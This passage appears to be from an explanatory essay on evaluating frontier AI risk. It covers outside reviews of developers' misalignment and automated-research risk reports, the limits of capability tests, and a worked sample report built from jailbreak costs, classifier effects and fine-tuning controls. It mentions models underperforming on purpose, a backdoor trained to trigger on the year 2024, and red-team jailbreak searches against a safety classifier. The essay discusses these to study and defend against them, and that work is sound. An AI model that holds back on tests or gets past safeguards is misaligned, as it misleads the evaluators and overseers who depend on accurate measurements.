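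Anthropic uses both arguments in the report's section on misalignment, which concerns models that act against their developer's intentions. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it makes other claims about the measures that should prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

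An agreement on those grounds lasts only until the models improve, even if every safeguard stays in place. Tests also stop providing evidence of inability as models begin to pass them, because a nearly perfect score can't show the upper limit of a model's ability. Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low, already had this problem. Its tests were saturated, so its claim that the models could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the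 company's early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers need enough access to check such arguments. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it removed nothing. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware and almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). METR saw much more for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at the company, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

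METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A reviewer with access to documents and staff can judge how well a developer elicited its model's abilities, but would also need the helpful-only model to repeat the work.

### When an elicited score is too high

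A helpful-only model's score may overstate what users can get from the released model. Most people who ask the released model for dangerous help will be refused by the model or blocked by a classifier, and those who get past both may receive less accurate answers. Some users also face fewer barriers than others, so no single score describes what all users can get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models still differ only in their safeguards, and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos.

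Fine-tuning adds the risk of teaching the model the ability being tested. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success would reveal little about what the model could do before training. Using training problems less like the test reduces this risk but makes it easier for the model to hold back only on the test. An evaluator can't fully avoid both errors, but can estimate how much the fine-tuning teaches by also applying it to a control model that lacks the ability.

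Tests with human participants come closer to measuring what users can achieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a biology exercise in Anthropic's November system card. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

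The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, which the model did not necessarily cause. Under METR's guidelines, such problems would probably count as spurious. The results may therefore understate the model's ability, while fairly reflecting what people with the same trouble would achieve. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biology threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. A developer that doesn't set that number in advance can explain away any score.

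### A sample report for one model

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 free-form questions about a dangerous technology. It chooses the best prompts on a separate set of questions, so that lucky choices do not inflate the test scores. It has decided in advance that a score of 60% calls for its strongest protections. It will keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own service, where an external classifier checks the traffic.

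| What the developer tested | Attempt rate | Conditional accuracy | Score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, plain prompt, no classifier | 25% | 48% | 12% | One run |
| Helpful-only model, plain prompt | 98% | 50% | 49% | One run |
| Helpful-only model, best of ten prompts | 100% | 56% | 56% | Three days of work |
| Helpful-only model, fine-tuned | 100% | 66% | 66% | 50 expert demonstrations, six weeks of work |
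| Public service, best jailbreak and best of ten prompts | 80% | 55% | 44% | $12,000 search for jailbreaks |

As a control, the developer takes an older model that lacks the knowledge and fine-tunes it on the same 50 demonstrations. The older model's score rises from 20% to 26%.

A red team also sends 4,000 attacks through the public service at $3 each. The developer counts an attack as reliable if it works on more than 75% of harmful requests. Two attacks meet that standard, so a reliable jailbreak costs about $6,000 to find. When the team repeats the search with the classifier switched off, 40 attacks are reliable, and the cost falls to $300 each. FAR.AI's ranking of commercial systems uses a similar cost measure.

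The developer can use the 25% attempt rate to help decide whether the model needs more refusal training before release. The developer should compare this rate with the attempt rate on harmless questions, in case the model already refuses too many of them.

Conditional accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions a model answers, shows whether the released model's score of 12% reflects weak ability. The released model got 48% of its answers right and the helpful-only model got 50%, so the refused questions were probably not much harder and refusals explain most of the difference in score. The estimate is rough because the released model answered only 50 questions.

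The fine-tuned score of 66% determines whether the developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the capability. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 59% to 73%. The control suggests that about 6 of the 66 points may come from teaching, but subtracting them still leaves the model at the 60% threshold. To argue inability, the developer would need a score clearly below the threshold, with a margin for methods it did not try. It therefore has to apply its strongest protections and argue that these safeguards make the model safe.

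The developer can use the same 66% to help decide how much to spend on protecting the weights and whether it could ever publish them, because anyone who had the weights could fine-tune the model without a classifier to block them.

Readers can use the effort figures to judge how far to trust that score as an upper limit on the model's capabilities. If a bad actor could pay for six months of expert work, a test based on six weeks of it is too weak.

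For the safeguards argument, the developer needs to know how much a reliable jailbreak costs. The classifier raises the cost from $300 to $6,000, although the search had only two successes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about $1,700 to $50,000. The increase is a strong reason to keep the classifier even if it blocks some harmless questions. A cost of $6,000 would deter a curious user, but not a well-funded group. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker pays almost nothing, so the developer also needs to know how quickly it can detect and block a new one.

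The jailbroken score of 44% is the best estimate of what a determined user could get from the public service now. The jailbreak barely reduced conditional accuracy, which was 55% with the jailbreak and 56% for the helpful-only model with the best of the same ten prompts. Most of the missing points come from questions that the service still blocked or the model still refused, and an attacker could ask those again.

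If the developer later loosens the classifier, it has to repeat the jailbreak search and the test of the public service, but not the helpful-only tests. If someone publishes a better fine-tuning method, the developer should measure the 66% figure again.
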